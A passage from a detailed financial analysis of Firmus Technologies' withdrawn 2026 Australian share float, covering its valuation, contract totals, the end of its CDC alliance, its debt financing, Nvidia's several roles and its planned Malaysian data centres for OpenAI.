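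The OpenAI contract was already part of the pitch to investors. Dina remarked that it was "doing the work of a prospectus" even though its value was undisclosed. A prospectus is the legal document that describes a company's business, accounts and risks to potential buyers of its shares. Investors normally trust it more than a press release because the company can be liable for misleading statements in it.

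Firmus also had a reason to hurry. According to Sean, some investors were to receive bonus shares if it had not floated by 30 November, which would shrink everyone else's stake in the company.

### A$11 a share

Bank of America, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and the Australian broker Morgans Financial ran the sale. Information Age reports that Morgan Stanley had suggested Firmus could be worth between US$65 billion and US$90 billion. In the week of 28 September, Firmus set the price at A$11 a share, which valued the company at A$43.7 billion, or US$30.4 billion. That was less than half the low end of Morgan Stanley's range. Banks usually price a float somewhat below their own estimate to attract buyers, but a gap this wide suggests that the range was what Firmus would be worth if it built everything on time.

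Even at A$11 a share, Firmus would have been worth more than the supermarket chain Coles and all but about 15 companies on the exchange, according to The Queenslander's *Hero to zero* (2026). The valuation implies nearly 4 billion shares. Firmus would have issued about 645 million of them to raise A$7.1 billion (about US$5 billion). The Bull's *Firmus IPO Officially Shelved* (2026) gives a maximum of US$5.5 billion, including a greenshoe, an option that lets the banks sell extra shares when demand is strong.

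Firmus set aside about half of the offer for existing investors, including Nvidia, Coatue, Blackstone and Jane Street (杨, *英伟达支持的Firmus取消IPO，AI数据中心融资遇冷*). All four had invested in August at a valuation of US$10.5 billion. If Firmus issued no other shares between then and the offer, that valuation works out at roughly A$4.50 a share, less than half of what the company asked the public to pay two months later.

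The arrangement left only about A$3.5 billion of shares for the banks to sell to outsiders. It also showed that investors who knew the company were expected to pay A$11, though a high price would have benefited them by raising the value of the shares they already held. The Bull reported that many prospective buyers felt Firmus was asking them to pay a premium mainly so that existing shareholders could sell. Their complaint is a little unfair, because the money for new shares goes to Firmus whoever buys them.

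The objection is stronger for the existing shares. Existing shareholders often agree not to sell for some months after a float, so that too many shares don't reach the market at once. The Bull reports that up to 58 per cent of Firmus's existing shares could have been traded from the first day. At A$11 each, those shares were worth about A$21 billion, six times the value of the shares offered to outsiders. 杨 reports that existing shareholders could sell up to 20 per cent of their holdings at once, which would be about A$7 billion, still twice the value of the outsiders' shares. The two reports may describe different groups of shareholders.

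### What Firmus disclosed about its business

Sean, citing Firmus's audited accounts, reports that the company lost US$68.2 million on revenue of US$50.8 million in the year to June 2026. A price of A$11 a share would have valued the company at about 600 times that revenue.

Firmus forecast a further loss of 77 million for the six months to December 2026. The Bull gives this figure in Australian dollars, while 杨, citing a draft of the prospectus, gives it in US dollars. US dollars are more likely, because the reported figures from Firmus's accounts are in that currency. If so, Firmus expected to lose more in those six months than in the whole year before, even though Melbourne had probably opened in August and should have been bringing in substantial rent.

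According to 杨, the draft contained no forecasts beyond June 2027. Most of the sites will open after that, so the draft left out the period investors most needed to know about. Before the withdrawal, The Bull described a profit forecast for the 2028 financial year, which therefore probably came from the banks or brokers, or from a less formal presentation.

The cost of the building programme is uncertain too. Information Age gives it once as US$51 billion for five data centres and once as "$51 billion", in an article where a plain dollar sign otherwise means Australian dollars. The cost per megawatt doesn't show which currency is right. For the 865 MW that Sean lists as planned or under construction, it would be US$59 million if the total is in US dollars and US$41 million if it is in Australian dollars, and Jensen Huang's figure of US$50 million falls between them.

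The financing plan suggests that the programme's $51 billion cost was in Australian dollars. Firmus intended to borrow around US$30 billion, The Queenslander reports, and to raise US$5 billion from the float. The total of US$35 billion is almost exactly A$51 billion. If the programme cost US$51 billion, Firmus would have been US$16 billion short. It might have hoped to cover that with customer payments or later share sales, but Australian dollars are the simpler explanation.

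Firmus planned to spend about A$4.4 billion of the proceeds, or roughly 60 per cent, on buying and deploying servers in Tasmania and Southeast Asia, according to Information Age. The Bull says the money was mainly to buy processors for Batam. The Malaysian project would presumably have had to wait for a share of the remaining proceeds, or for borrowed money.

Much of the cash would therefore have gone to Nvidia, which is a shareholder in Firmus as well as its supplier. Some investors disliked this circular arrangement, 杨 reports. Any company building such a site would probably buy from Nvidia, so the spending is not suspicious in itself. But Nvidia recovers part of its investment by selling chips to Firmus, so the investment is weaker evidence that Firmus will be profitable.

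Firmus also depends on a few customers. Of the 46 MW it has running, 42 MW serve Meta. OpenAI was to be another large customer, which would reduce the dependence on Meta, but Firmus could still lose revenue if either company delayed a project or negotiated a lower rent.

### US$72.8 billion or US$19.4 billion of contracts

Sean found two totals, US$53.4 billion apart, for the revenue Firmus expects from its contracts. Firmus reportedly put the total at US$72.8 billion in the offer document. In a letter published with the annual accounts, the directors put future contracts with big technology companies at US$19.4 billion.

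The accounts run to 30 June, so contracts signed over the summer could in principle explain the difference. OpenAI's is the only large contract Firmus is known to have signed in that time. At the usual prices for long contracts, the 75 MW to 133 MW that seems most likely for Malaysia would bring in US$3.6 billion to US$12.4 billion over five years, at most a quarter of the difference. A five-year contract would account for all of it only if OpenAI rented at least 570 MW, far more than the highest estimate for the Malaysian sites.

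Batam explains more, because US$19.4 billion is too small to include its contracts, forecast at US$25 billion to US$30 billion over six years. The Business Times' *Australia’s AI startup Firmus and Singapore-based DayOne to build Indonesia data centre* (2026) reported that forecast on 29 June, a day before the accounting year ended, so the contracts were not new when Firmus wrote the offer document. The directors apparently counted only big customers, and most of Batam's are to be young AI companies.

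| Part of the total | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Big technology companies, from the directors' letter | US$19.4 billion |
| Batam | US$25 billion to US$30 billion |
| OpenAI in Malaysia, over five years | US$3.6 billion to US$12.4 billion |
| Not explained | US$11 billion to US$25 billion |
| Total in the offer document | US$72.8 billion |

The table assumes that the directors left OpenAI out. They may have written their letter after 8 September and included it, which would raise the unexplained part to US$23–28 billion. That part could come from Tasmania, where Firmus has announced a lot of capacity but named no customers. In the offer document, Firmus may also have counted optional extensions that the directors did not.

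The larger total is plausible, since spread over 900 MW it comes to about US$81 million per megawatt, or between four and eight years' rent at the usual prices. The difference between the totals therefore seems to come mostly from which customers Firmus counted, and less from OpenAI's contract. Lenders prefer large customers, so they would still care which total they were looking at.

Information Age also gives a figure of "$20 billion in combined contract revenue" once all the sites are online in 2028. This may be the directors' total, rounded up. It could also be a yearly amount in Australian dollars. A$20 billion is about US$14 billion, or US$15 million for each of the 911 megawatts, and five years at that rate would come to roughly the US$72.8 billion in the offer document.

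### The end of the alliance with CDC

On Tuesday 6 October Greg Boorer, the founder of CDC Data Centres, revealed that CDC and Firmus had abandoned their plan to build AI data centres around Australia. The plan, the 1.6 GW version of Project Southgate, had a budget of up to A$73.3 billion. Boorer said the two sides were "misaligned". Information Age reports that Oliver Curtis of Firmus told Startup Daily they had "mutually agreed earlier this year" not to proceed.

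The two accounts could both be true, since companies that want different things may well agree to part, and neither man said who had raised the idea. But Boorer's word suggests a disagreement, while Curtis's version makes the decision sound routine and dates it to well before the float.

That date is awkward for Firmus because in mid-September Dina was still describing Southgate as the company's flagship in Australia. If Firmus and CDC had already dropped the plan, the public did not yet know, and many investors learned of it from CDC's founder in the week they had to decide whether to buy.

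The A$73.3 billion figure overstates the commercial damage. The firm part of the alliance was the Melbourne site, which Firmus still operates in CDC's building. The float was to pay for Batam, Tasmania and other sites outside the alliance, and CDC had no announced role in Malaysia. But the plan with CDC had helped treble Firmus's valuation in autumn 2025. Investors could reasonably wonder how much of the new plan, also mostly unbuilt, would survive another year.

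### From A$11 to withdrawal

By then the banks were running the bookbuild, the stage of an IPO at which large investors say how many shares they want and at what price. The banks use these bids to set the price and allocate the shares. Information Age reports that Firmus's banks and brokers had claimed interest was "well in excess of the offer size". Such claims are easy to make early on, because an investor who expresses interest can still bid low or not at all.

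On Wednesday night, 7 October, the banks were considering cutting the price to A$9. On Thursday, newspapers reported that the banks were trying to rescue the sale at about A$8.25. 杨, citing Bloomberg, says that the price fell as low as A$8 and that Firmus tried to keep it from going below A$8.25. The table assumes the same number of shares at each price.

| Price per share | Value of Firmus | Multiple of the August valuation |
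|---|---|---|
| A$11 | US$30.4 billion | 2.9 |
| A$9 | about US$24.9 billion | 2.4 |
| A$8.25 | about US$22.8 billion | 2.2 |
| A$8 | about US$22.1 billion | 2.1 |

The lowest price was only a quarter to a third of the value Morgan Stanley had suggested, but it would still have left the August investors with a large paper profit.

The order book closed on Thursday without a confirmed price or structure, according to The Bull. Firmus withdrew the share sale on Friday morning. Its board cited "recent market volatility" and said the available terms did not reflect the strength of the business. The company would seek private funding instead and consider other public and private options.

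A lower share price would also have left Firmus with less to spend. At A$8.25, the same number of new shares would have raised about A$5.3 billion instead of A$7.1 billion. To make up the difference, Firmus would have had to sell more shares at a price its existing shareholders already disliked.

Shareholders in Maas Group, an industrial company in New South Wales, had the most visible loss. Maas owns 3.2 per cent of Firmus and is one of its suppliers. The Bull reports that Maas shares fell 22 per cent on Thursday and 32 per cent over the week.

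### Why investors did not buy

Firmus was right that markets were difficult. The interest rate on ten-year American government debt reached 5.36 per cent that week, the highest in 24 years according to 杨. Firmus intends to borrow US$30 billion, so each extra percentage point would cost it about US$300 million a year, six times its revenue for the year to June.

Other data centre companies were having trouble. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, had paused its IPO in late September. The American securities regulator had asked it more questions, and investors doubted both its valuation of about US$60 billion and its reliance on OpenAI as a customer. News of delays at a 1.3 GW Oracle project came out in the week Firmus withdrew. Cheng (2026), in *Firmus Technologies withdraws ASX IPO as investors question AI infrastructure risk*, sees Firmus's withdrawal as evidence of growing scrutiny of the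 whole industry's valuations, funding needs and ability to build.

But investors were still funding the industry. The British neocloud Nscale had just raised US$3.36 billion through debt that can convert into shares. DayOne, Firmus's partner in Batam, was planning to raise up to US$5 billion in the United States as early as November, at a valuation of US$20 billion, a third less than Firmus wanted for itself.

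The valuation better explains why the sale failed. Most of the objections 杨 collects from Australian investors are about paying too much for too little evidence. Kirit Hara of the fund manager Merlon said the firm's process did not let it buy hopes and dreams. Romano Sala Tenna of Katana questioned the basic arithmetic. Joseph Koh of Blackwattle saw too many unknowns to take part. Lochlan Halloway, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, was wary of how sharply the valuation had risen in a short time. *AI data centre frenzy* (Weisenberger, 2026) likewise contrasts the valuation with the unproven company's revenue.

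The banks knew that Firmus's current finances could not support the price, so they used an unusual measure that 杨 describes, citing the Breakingviews columnist Antony Currie. Analysts often divide a company's enterprise value (the value of its shares plus its net debt) by its yearly profit before interest and tax. A low result means the company is cheap. Firmus's banks used the net debt expected one year ahead and the profit expected two years ahead. They reasoned that data centre developers borrow up to 90 per cent of the construction cost and can start earning about a year later, so current figures are a poor guide to the company's value.

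Morningstar's estimates show how sensitive this method is to forecast earnings. Morningstar put Firmus's debt at about US$30 billion, roughly six times forecast earnings, which implies earnings of about US$5 billion a year. Firmus planned to borrow that money over time and did not owe it yet. At A$11 a share, the enterprise value would be about US$60 billion, or 12 times earnings. If earnings turned out 10 per cent lower and investors still valued Firmus at 12 times earnings, the enterprise value would fall by US$6 billion. The debt would stay the same, so the shares would lose the full US$6 billion, or 20 per cent of their value.

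Delays are just as harmful, because the method depends on the profit arriving on time. If a permit or a grid connection comes a year late, the profit expected in two years comes in three, while interest on the debt keeps adding up. Firmus's Launceston site was already late when the banks were selling the shares.

The unbuilt sites were therefore a large part of the valuation problem. NEXTDC, an established Australian competitor, had about 25 per cent of its capacity operating, according to The Bull, against Firmus's 5 per cent. Ke Yan of Shenton Research told Reuters that the dividing line for data centre floats was whether customers had signed and power was available. Firmus had signed customers but had not announced a power supply for several of its sites. Rob Talevski, chief executive of the broker WeBull Australia, thought that growing local opposition to data centres would also make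 building harder. The Queenslander reports that both of Firmus's planned Tasmanian projects had met such opposition.

The effect of governance concerns is harder to judge. Curtis, who has a conviction for insider trading, holds 13.3 per cent of Firmus, and the founders are related: Tim Rosenfield is Curtis's cousin and Jonathan Levee is a brother-in-law. Some funds may have stayed away for these reasons without saying so. But the conviction had been public for a decade and had not stopped Nvidia and Blackstone from investing in August. The late news about CDC probably did more harm, because it made investors wonder what else they had not been told.

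A 25 per cent price cut did not bring in many buyers, which suggests either that investors wanted a much bigger cut or that many would not buy at any price until more of the sites were running. A sudden cut can also frighten investors who were ready to pay more, because they take it as a sign that others are staying away.

### What the OpenAI contract did for the sale

The contract gave Firmus a famous customer just as the investor meetings began. It may have encouraged Firmus to aim for US$5 billion, though the Batam project had already increased its need for money and the August round had nearly doubled its valuation.

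The OpenAI contract was large but came with no figures, so an analyst who wanted to include it in a forecast could arrive at a yearly rent of US$0.7 billion or US$2.5 billion from equally reasonable guesses. None of the objections that 杨 quotes mentions OpenAI, but the contract might have been one of the unknowns Koh had in mind.

The contract also increased the amount Firmus had to raise. At US$50 million per megawatt, sites of 75 MW to 133 MW would cost US$3.8 billion to US$6.7 billion, about as much as the whole float. Firmus has to build before it can collect rent, so a new contract strains its finances for a year or two before improving them.

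OpenAI's finances were another concern. SB Energy's troubles in September had shown that some investors regarded reliance on OpenAI as a risk. On 8 October, the Financial Times report on OpenAI's revenue pushed down shares in CoreWeave and Oracle in New York. Trading there ended a few hours before Firmus withdrew on Friday morning in Australia. The news can't have caused the weak demand, because the banks had been discussing a lower price since Wednesday, but it would have made it harder to rescue the sale at the last minute.

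Talevski thought Firmus could still float later at a lower valuation, because investors forget quickly. Its chip suppliers were less likely to wait. Cedar News' *Scrapped Firmus float casts doubt on billions in AI data centre builds* (2026) reported on 29 October that the stalled float had put billions of dollars of chip purchases in doubt, citing records filed with the financial regulator.

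## How the Malaysian sites are to be paid for since October 2026

By early December 2026, Firmus had not said how it would pay for its two Malaysian sites. After withdrawing its stock market float, it was raising money mainly for Batam, where payments for chips were falling due. At Jensen Huang's figure of US$50 million per megawatt, the Malaysian sites would need another US$3.8 billion to US$6.7 billion.

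### Why a profitable contract can leave a supplier short of cash

A neocloud normally signs its customer first, because lenders want to see the contract. It then pays a deposit to reserve the chips and pays the builders as they work. The lenders release their loan in stages, often as equipment arrives. The customer starts paying only when it can use the chips, which may be more than a year after it signed.

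This example uses invented figures, in US dollars. A supplier has $200 million of its own cash and a site that will cost $1 billion. A lender has agreed to advance $800 million when the chips arrive, and a customer has signed to pay $25 million a month for five years, or $1.5 billion in total.

| Month | What happens | Paid out | Received | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The supplier pays a deposit on the chips | 100 | 0 | 100 |
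| 1 to 9 | Builders put up the hall and install the cooling | 200 | 0 | −100 |
| 10 | The chips arrive, the supplier pays the rest of their price, and the lender releases the loan | 700 | 800 | 0 |
| 11 to 14 | Technicians test the site while interest and power bills add up | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| 15 | The customer makes its first monthly payment | 18 | 25 | −13 |

From month 15 the supplier pays 18 a month for the loan, power and staff, and keeps 7 a month, or 420 over five years. After recovering the 200 it put in and the 20 it spent during testing, it has a profit of 200.

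But the supplier runs out of money about halfway through construction, and by month 9 it is 100 short. The loan can't cover the gap, because the lender is waiting for the chips and there is no finished hall to put them in. The shortfall therefore holds up a loan of 800 and a contract worth 1,500.

Companies fill this gap by selling shares, borrowing at a higher rate, or asking the customer to pay part of the rent in advance. CoreWeave has collected US$2.1 billion in advances from its customers. Neither Firmus nor OpenAI has announced an advance for Malaysia. The float would have given Firmus the kind of cash that a project needs early, so losing it did more damage than one would expect from its share of the total budget.

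### The US$10 billion loan

In February 2026, Firmus announced a loan facility of up to US$10 billion, led by Blackstone's funds with Coatue taking part, according to Allens (2026), the law firm that advised Blackstone. Firmus can't withdraw the full amount at will. Milbank says that Firmus can draw on the loan against long-term contracts it has signed with big cloud companies and other "blue-chip" AI customers.

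The loan is senior, meaning that Firmus must repay these lenders before lower-ranking ones, and secured, meaning that the lenders can seize pledged assets if Firmus fails to pay. The law firms do not list those assets, but in loans of this kind they usually include the chips and the right to collect the customer's rent.

It is unclear whether Firmus can use the loan outside Australia. Milbank says the loan is for equipping Melbourne and then other Australian locations, and Allens describes a national rollout. *Latham Represents Coatue in Connection With Blackstone and Coatue's US$10 Billion Debt* (2026), from Coatue's lawyers Latham & Watkins, also describes a national rollout and ties the money to Project Southgate. These announcements are short, and the agreement itself may allow broader use.

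Firmus is seeking separate debt for Batam, possibly because the first loan is limited to Australia or because Batam's customers are too young to count as blue-chip. OpenAI is more likely to count, so location may be the only obstacle to using the first loan in Malaysia, and the lenders could agree to remove that obstacle.

The loan may well have room for the Malaysian sites. Epoch AI put the cost of the Melbourne site at US$1.6 billion, and the 84 MW in Launceston would cost about US$4.2 billion at Huang's figure. Together they would use less than US$6 billion of the limit, leaving about US$4 billion, which is roughly the low estimate for Malaysia. Firmus has dropped the national programme that was to use much of that remainder, but it may prefer to keep the money for Bell Bay if it gets permission and a customer there.

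Blackstone and Coatue also own shares in Firmus. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Firmus raises $2bn more, doubling its value to over $10.5bn*, lists both among the investors in the August round. They would lose money on their shares if Firmus collapsed, so they have a reason to be patient about the loan. But as secured lenders, they would still recover money before the other shareholders.

### The bills for Batam

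Firmus has committed to buy US$8.3 billion of chips for Batam, according to Sean, who cites its audited accounts. Up to US$550 million of that was due in advance by December 2026. This is about 7 per cent of the order but nearly 11 times Firmus's revenue for the year to June. The US$2 billion that Firmus raised in August could cover the advance, unless the company has already spent too much of it on construction. Firmus has not said whether it has paid the advance.

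The order probably covers most of the chips for the site. Batam is to use GB300s, as Melbourne does, and Epoch AI estimates that Melbourne cost about US$39 million per megawatt. Subtracting US$11 million for the building and cooling leaves US$28 million per megawatt, or about US$10 billion for the computers in a 360 MW site. The use of GB300s also explains why Firmus expects about 470 processors per megawatt at Batam, which looked too high for Vera Rubin but is close to Melbourne's figure of about 450.

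The 30 November deadline for Firmus to float has also passed without a listing, so the company presumably owes bonus shares to the investors who negotiated them, unless they agreed to wait. It has not disclosed how many. The bonus shares cost Firmus no cash, but anyone who buys new shares now will want a lower price to make up for them.

### The search for private money

On 9 October, the day it withdrew the float, Firmus was already talking to its existing investors about raising US$2 billion to US$3 billion privately, according to TMTPost's *据称Firmus在搁置IPO计划后寻求融资至多30亿美元*. Those investors had planned to buy about half of the float, or roughly US$2.5 billion of shares, which is about the amount Firmus was now seeking. The new funding might combine shares and debt, and it was not clear whether Nvidia would take part.

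Later that month, Nvidia was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Firmus, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Back GPU Cloud Provider Firmus After Investors Balk*. That is a small sum for Nvidia, whose revenue was US$115.8 billion in its latest quarter. For Firmus, US$500 million would almost cover the advance payments on the chips for Batam.

Firmus and its investors also have to agree on a price. At the August valuation of US$10.5 billion, an investment of US$2.5 billion would buy about 19 per cent of the company. At twice that valuation, it would buy about 11 per cent. The founders will want the higher valuation, but public investors have just refused to pay that much.

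By late November Firmus was concentrating on debt. The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed AI company Firmus mulls US$1.5 billion bond offering after shelving IPO* (2026) described talks with banks and investors about a package of up to about US$4 billion. Two months earlier Firmus had wanted US$7.5 billion, close to the US$7.75 billion it will still owe for Batam's chips after the advance payments. A US$4 billion package would leave about US$3.75 billion of the chip bill to find elsewhere. That is more than the whole private round discussed in October, and some of that round might be debt already included in the US$4 billion.

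The package would include a bond of about US$1.5 billion and a bank loan, both due within 69 months. Bondholders and banks would have an equal claim on Firmus's assets. The package would also include mezzanine debt, which carries a higher interest rate because Firmus would repay it only after the bond and the bank loan. The bond might yield about 8 per cent, or US$120 million a year, more than twice Firmus's latest annual revenue. The interest rate on the bank loan would be 3.25 percentage points above a market benchmark and would rise and fall with it.

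The Business Times reports that at least two international agencies have rated the proposed bond BBB. That is investment grade, which is surprisingly good for a company that lost US$68.2 million last year. The agencies probably looked mainly at the rent from Batam, because Nvidia supports the credit of the customers there. As far as is publicly known, the Malaysian sites have no such support.

Firmus does not appear to have closed the private share sale, the Nvidia investment or the debt package by early December. It hoped to issue the bond before the end of the year if market conditions allowed.

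In June, Tim Rosenfield called volatility in AI stocks "largely irrelevant" to how Firmus was building its business, The Next Web reported. Four months later, the company said it had withdrawn its float because of market volatility. Rosenfield may have been right about demand, since customers kept signing, but Firmus can't serve them without money from investors, which depends on the markets.

### Where Malaysia stood in early December

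Neither company has announced a change to the OpenAI contract since September. In mid-November Sean still counted OpenAI as a customer and Kuala Lumpur as a planned location. All five of Firmus's unopened sites were at an early stage in October, according to *Australian Nvidia-backed AI data centre operator Firmus scraps $5 billion IPO* (Murdoch and Chen, 2026). Firmus has not reported starting construction in Malaysia since then.

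The lack of announced funding does not yet mean the project is delayed. Firmus's target is September 2028, so it may not have to pay for most of the racks until late 2027 or 2028. It will need money for the halls and deposits earlier, probably during 2027. Its bills for Batam should be at their highest by then, because the chips for that site are due through 2027 and 2028.

The American licence requirement makes the payments harder to schedule. A lender is unlikely to want to advance money for chips that might not be allowed into Malaysia, but Firmus may have to pay a deposit long before a licence arrives. The Business Times mentions closer American scrutiny of where chips are sent as part of the background to Firmus's fundraising.

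At the usual rates for long contracts, OpenAI would pay between US$48.5 million and US$93.5 million in rent per megawatt over five years. Building costs about US$50 million per megawatt, so rent at the bottom of that range would not repay the cost of the site in five years, before interest and power. For the Malaysian sites to make money, Firmus must therefore have agreed a higher rent or a contract longer than five years, or expect to build for less.

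Interest alone could take between a fifth and nearly two-fifths of OpenAI's rent in the first full year. If Firmus borrowed 80 per cent of the cost at 9 per cent, the rate that IREN pays on borrowing for customers with weaker credit than Microsoft, it would pay US$3.6 million in interest per megawatt that year.

### Nvidia on several sides of the deal

Nvidia owns shares in Firmus, and Firmus buys Nvidia's chips. Nvidia contributed to Firmus's April funding round, and Bloomberg reported that month that the money would go towards deploying hardware based on Nvidia's upcoming technology. In Malaysia, Firmus will rent the chips to OpenAI, in which Nvidia also owns shares. Critics call this circular financing because some of the money Nvidia invests comes back to it as sales.

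w.media's *Firmus & DayOne to co-develop 360MW Nvidia AI factory in Batam* (2026) reported that Nvidia will also share in the rental revenue in Batam. Nvidia supports the customers' credit there. If those customers fail, Nvidia could have to pay Firmus's lenders or find other users for the chips, depending on terms that are not public.

Manufacturers such as aircraft and tractor makers have long lent to their customers or guaranteed their loans. They are often better placed than a bank to do this, because they know what the equipment is worth and can find another user for it. Nvidia also has a good commercial reason to support neoclouds, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design their own AI chips and Nvidia therefore needs other large buyers.

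The amounts also suggest that Nvidia is not simply paying for its own sales. The four share rounds that Firmus announced in 2025 and 2026 raised about US$3 billion from all investors. Even if Nvidia had provided half of that, it would have covered less than a fifth of the US$8.3 billion order for Batam. Most of the money has to come from lenders, who can examine the contracts and refuse. Public investors refused in October, even though Nvidia was a shareholder.

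The worry is that a small investment from Nvidia helps to attract much larger loans. Lenders may take the investment as a sign that Firmus is sound, but Nvidia would gain from selling the chips even if its shares in Firmus later lost value. Sales that Nvidia has helped to finance also make demand for AI chips look stronger than it otherwise would. In a downturn, Nvidia's sales and the value of its shareholdings would fall while its customers called on its credit support. This happened to telephone equipment makers such as Lucent around 2001, when the young telecoms companies they had lent to went bankrupt.

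The Bank of England has warned about the risks that debt-financed AI investment poses to the financial system. Firmus is far too small to threaten that system, but its own finances are complicated. Nvidia, Blackstone and Coatue each have more than one role, and outsiders can't see the terms that determine who pays if something goes wrong.

For the Malaysian sites, OpenAI's ability to pay is a bigger concern than the circular flow of Nvidia's money. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI helps a little by giving OpenAI more cash for rent, but it does not oblige Nvidia to pay the rent if OpenAI can't.

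### Who would lose money

If Firmus opens the sites late, its shareholders lose first. Firmus would go without rent, estimated at between US$60 million and US$210 million a month for both sites together, while paying interest on whatever it had borrowed. It would receive that rent later if the contract runs for a fixed time after opening, but would lose it if the contract ends on a fixed date.

OpenAI would lose much less from a delay. It probably wouldn't have to pay during the delay, and the Malaysian capacity is a small part of what it has ordered. But it would have to find replacement computing at short notice, and renting for a few months can cost more than twice as much per megawatt as a long contract. Tenaga Nasional, the Malaysian utility, could have lines and substations that nobody was using yet, though its supply agreement might require Firmus to pay for reserved power even if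 it wasn't using it.

If OpenAI could not pay, the take-or-pay clause would be worth little. Firmus would still have the chips and could look for another tenant, but it would be competing with much larger suppliers. OpenAI has signed contracts worth US$730.4 billion with them, and they would also be trying to rent out their empty capacity. In the invented example, a new tenant paying two-thirds of the old rent would bring in about 17 a month, less than the 18 the supplier has to pay out.

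Firmus's shareholders would then bear the first losses, followed by any mezzanine lenders. The senior lenders would lose money only if the chips and the new rent were worth less than the remaining debt. This is more likely early in the contract, when Firmus has repaid little and the chips are losing value fast. Nvidia would lose on its shares in both companies, and a landlord in Kuala Lumpur could lose its tenant.

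If OpenAI's contract has a fixed price, a fall in rental prices would hurt OpenAI first, because it would have to keep paying the old rent while rivals rented similar chips for less. OpenAI might then press Firmus for a discount, and Firmus could find it hard to refuse a customer it needs for future sites. Firmus would also earn less from any Malaysian capacity OpenAI had not taken, and from the chips after the contract ended.

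Lenders can protect themselves against lower prices by requiring Firmus to repay the debt before the customer's contract runs out. The proposed Batam debt seems to follow this rule, since its 69-month term is slightly shorter than the six years covered by Firmus's revenue forecast. In Malaysia, the length of the OpenAI contract will limit how long Firmus can borrow. A three-year contract would force it to repay the debt much faster than a six-year one and leave a larger funding gap for shareholders to fill.
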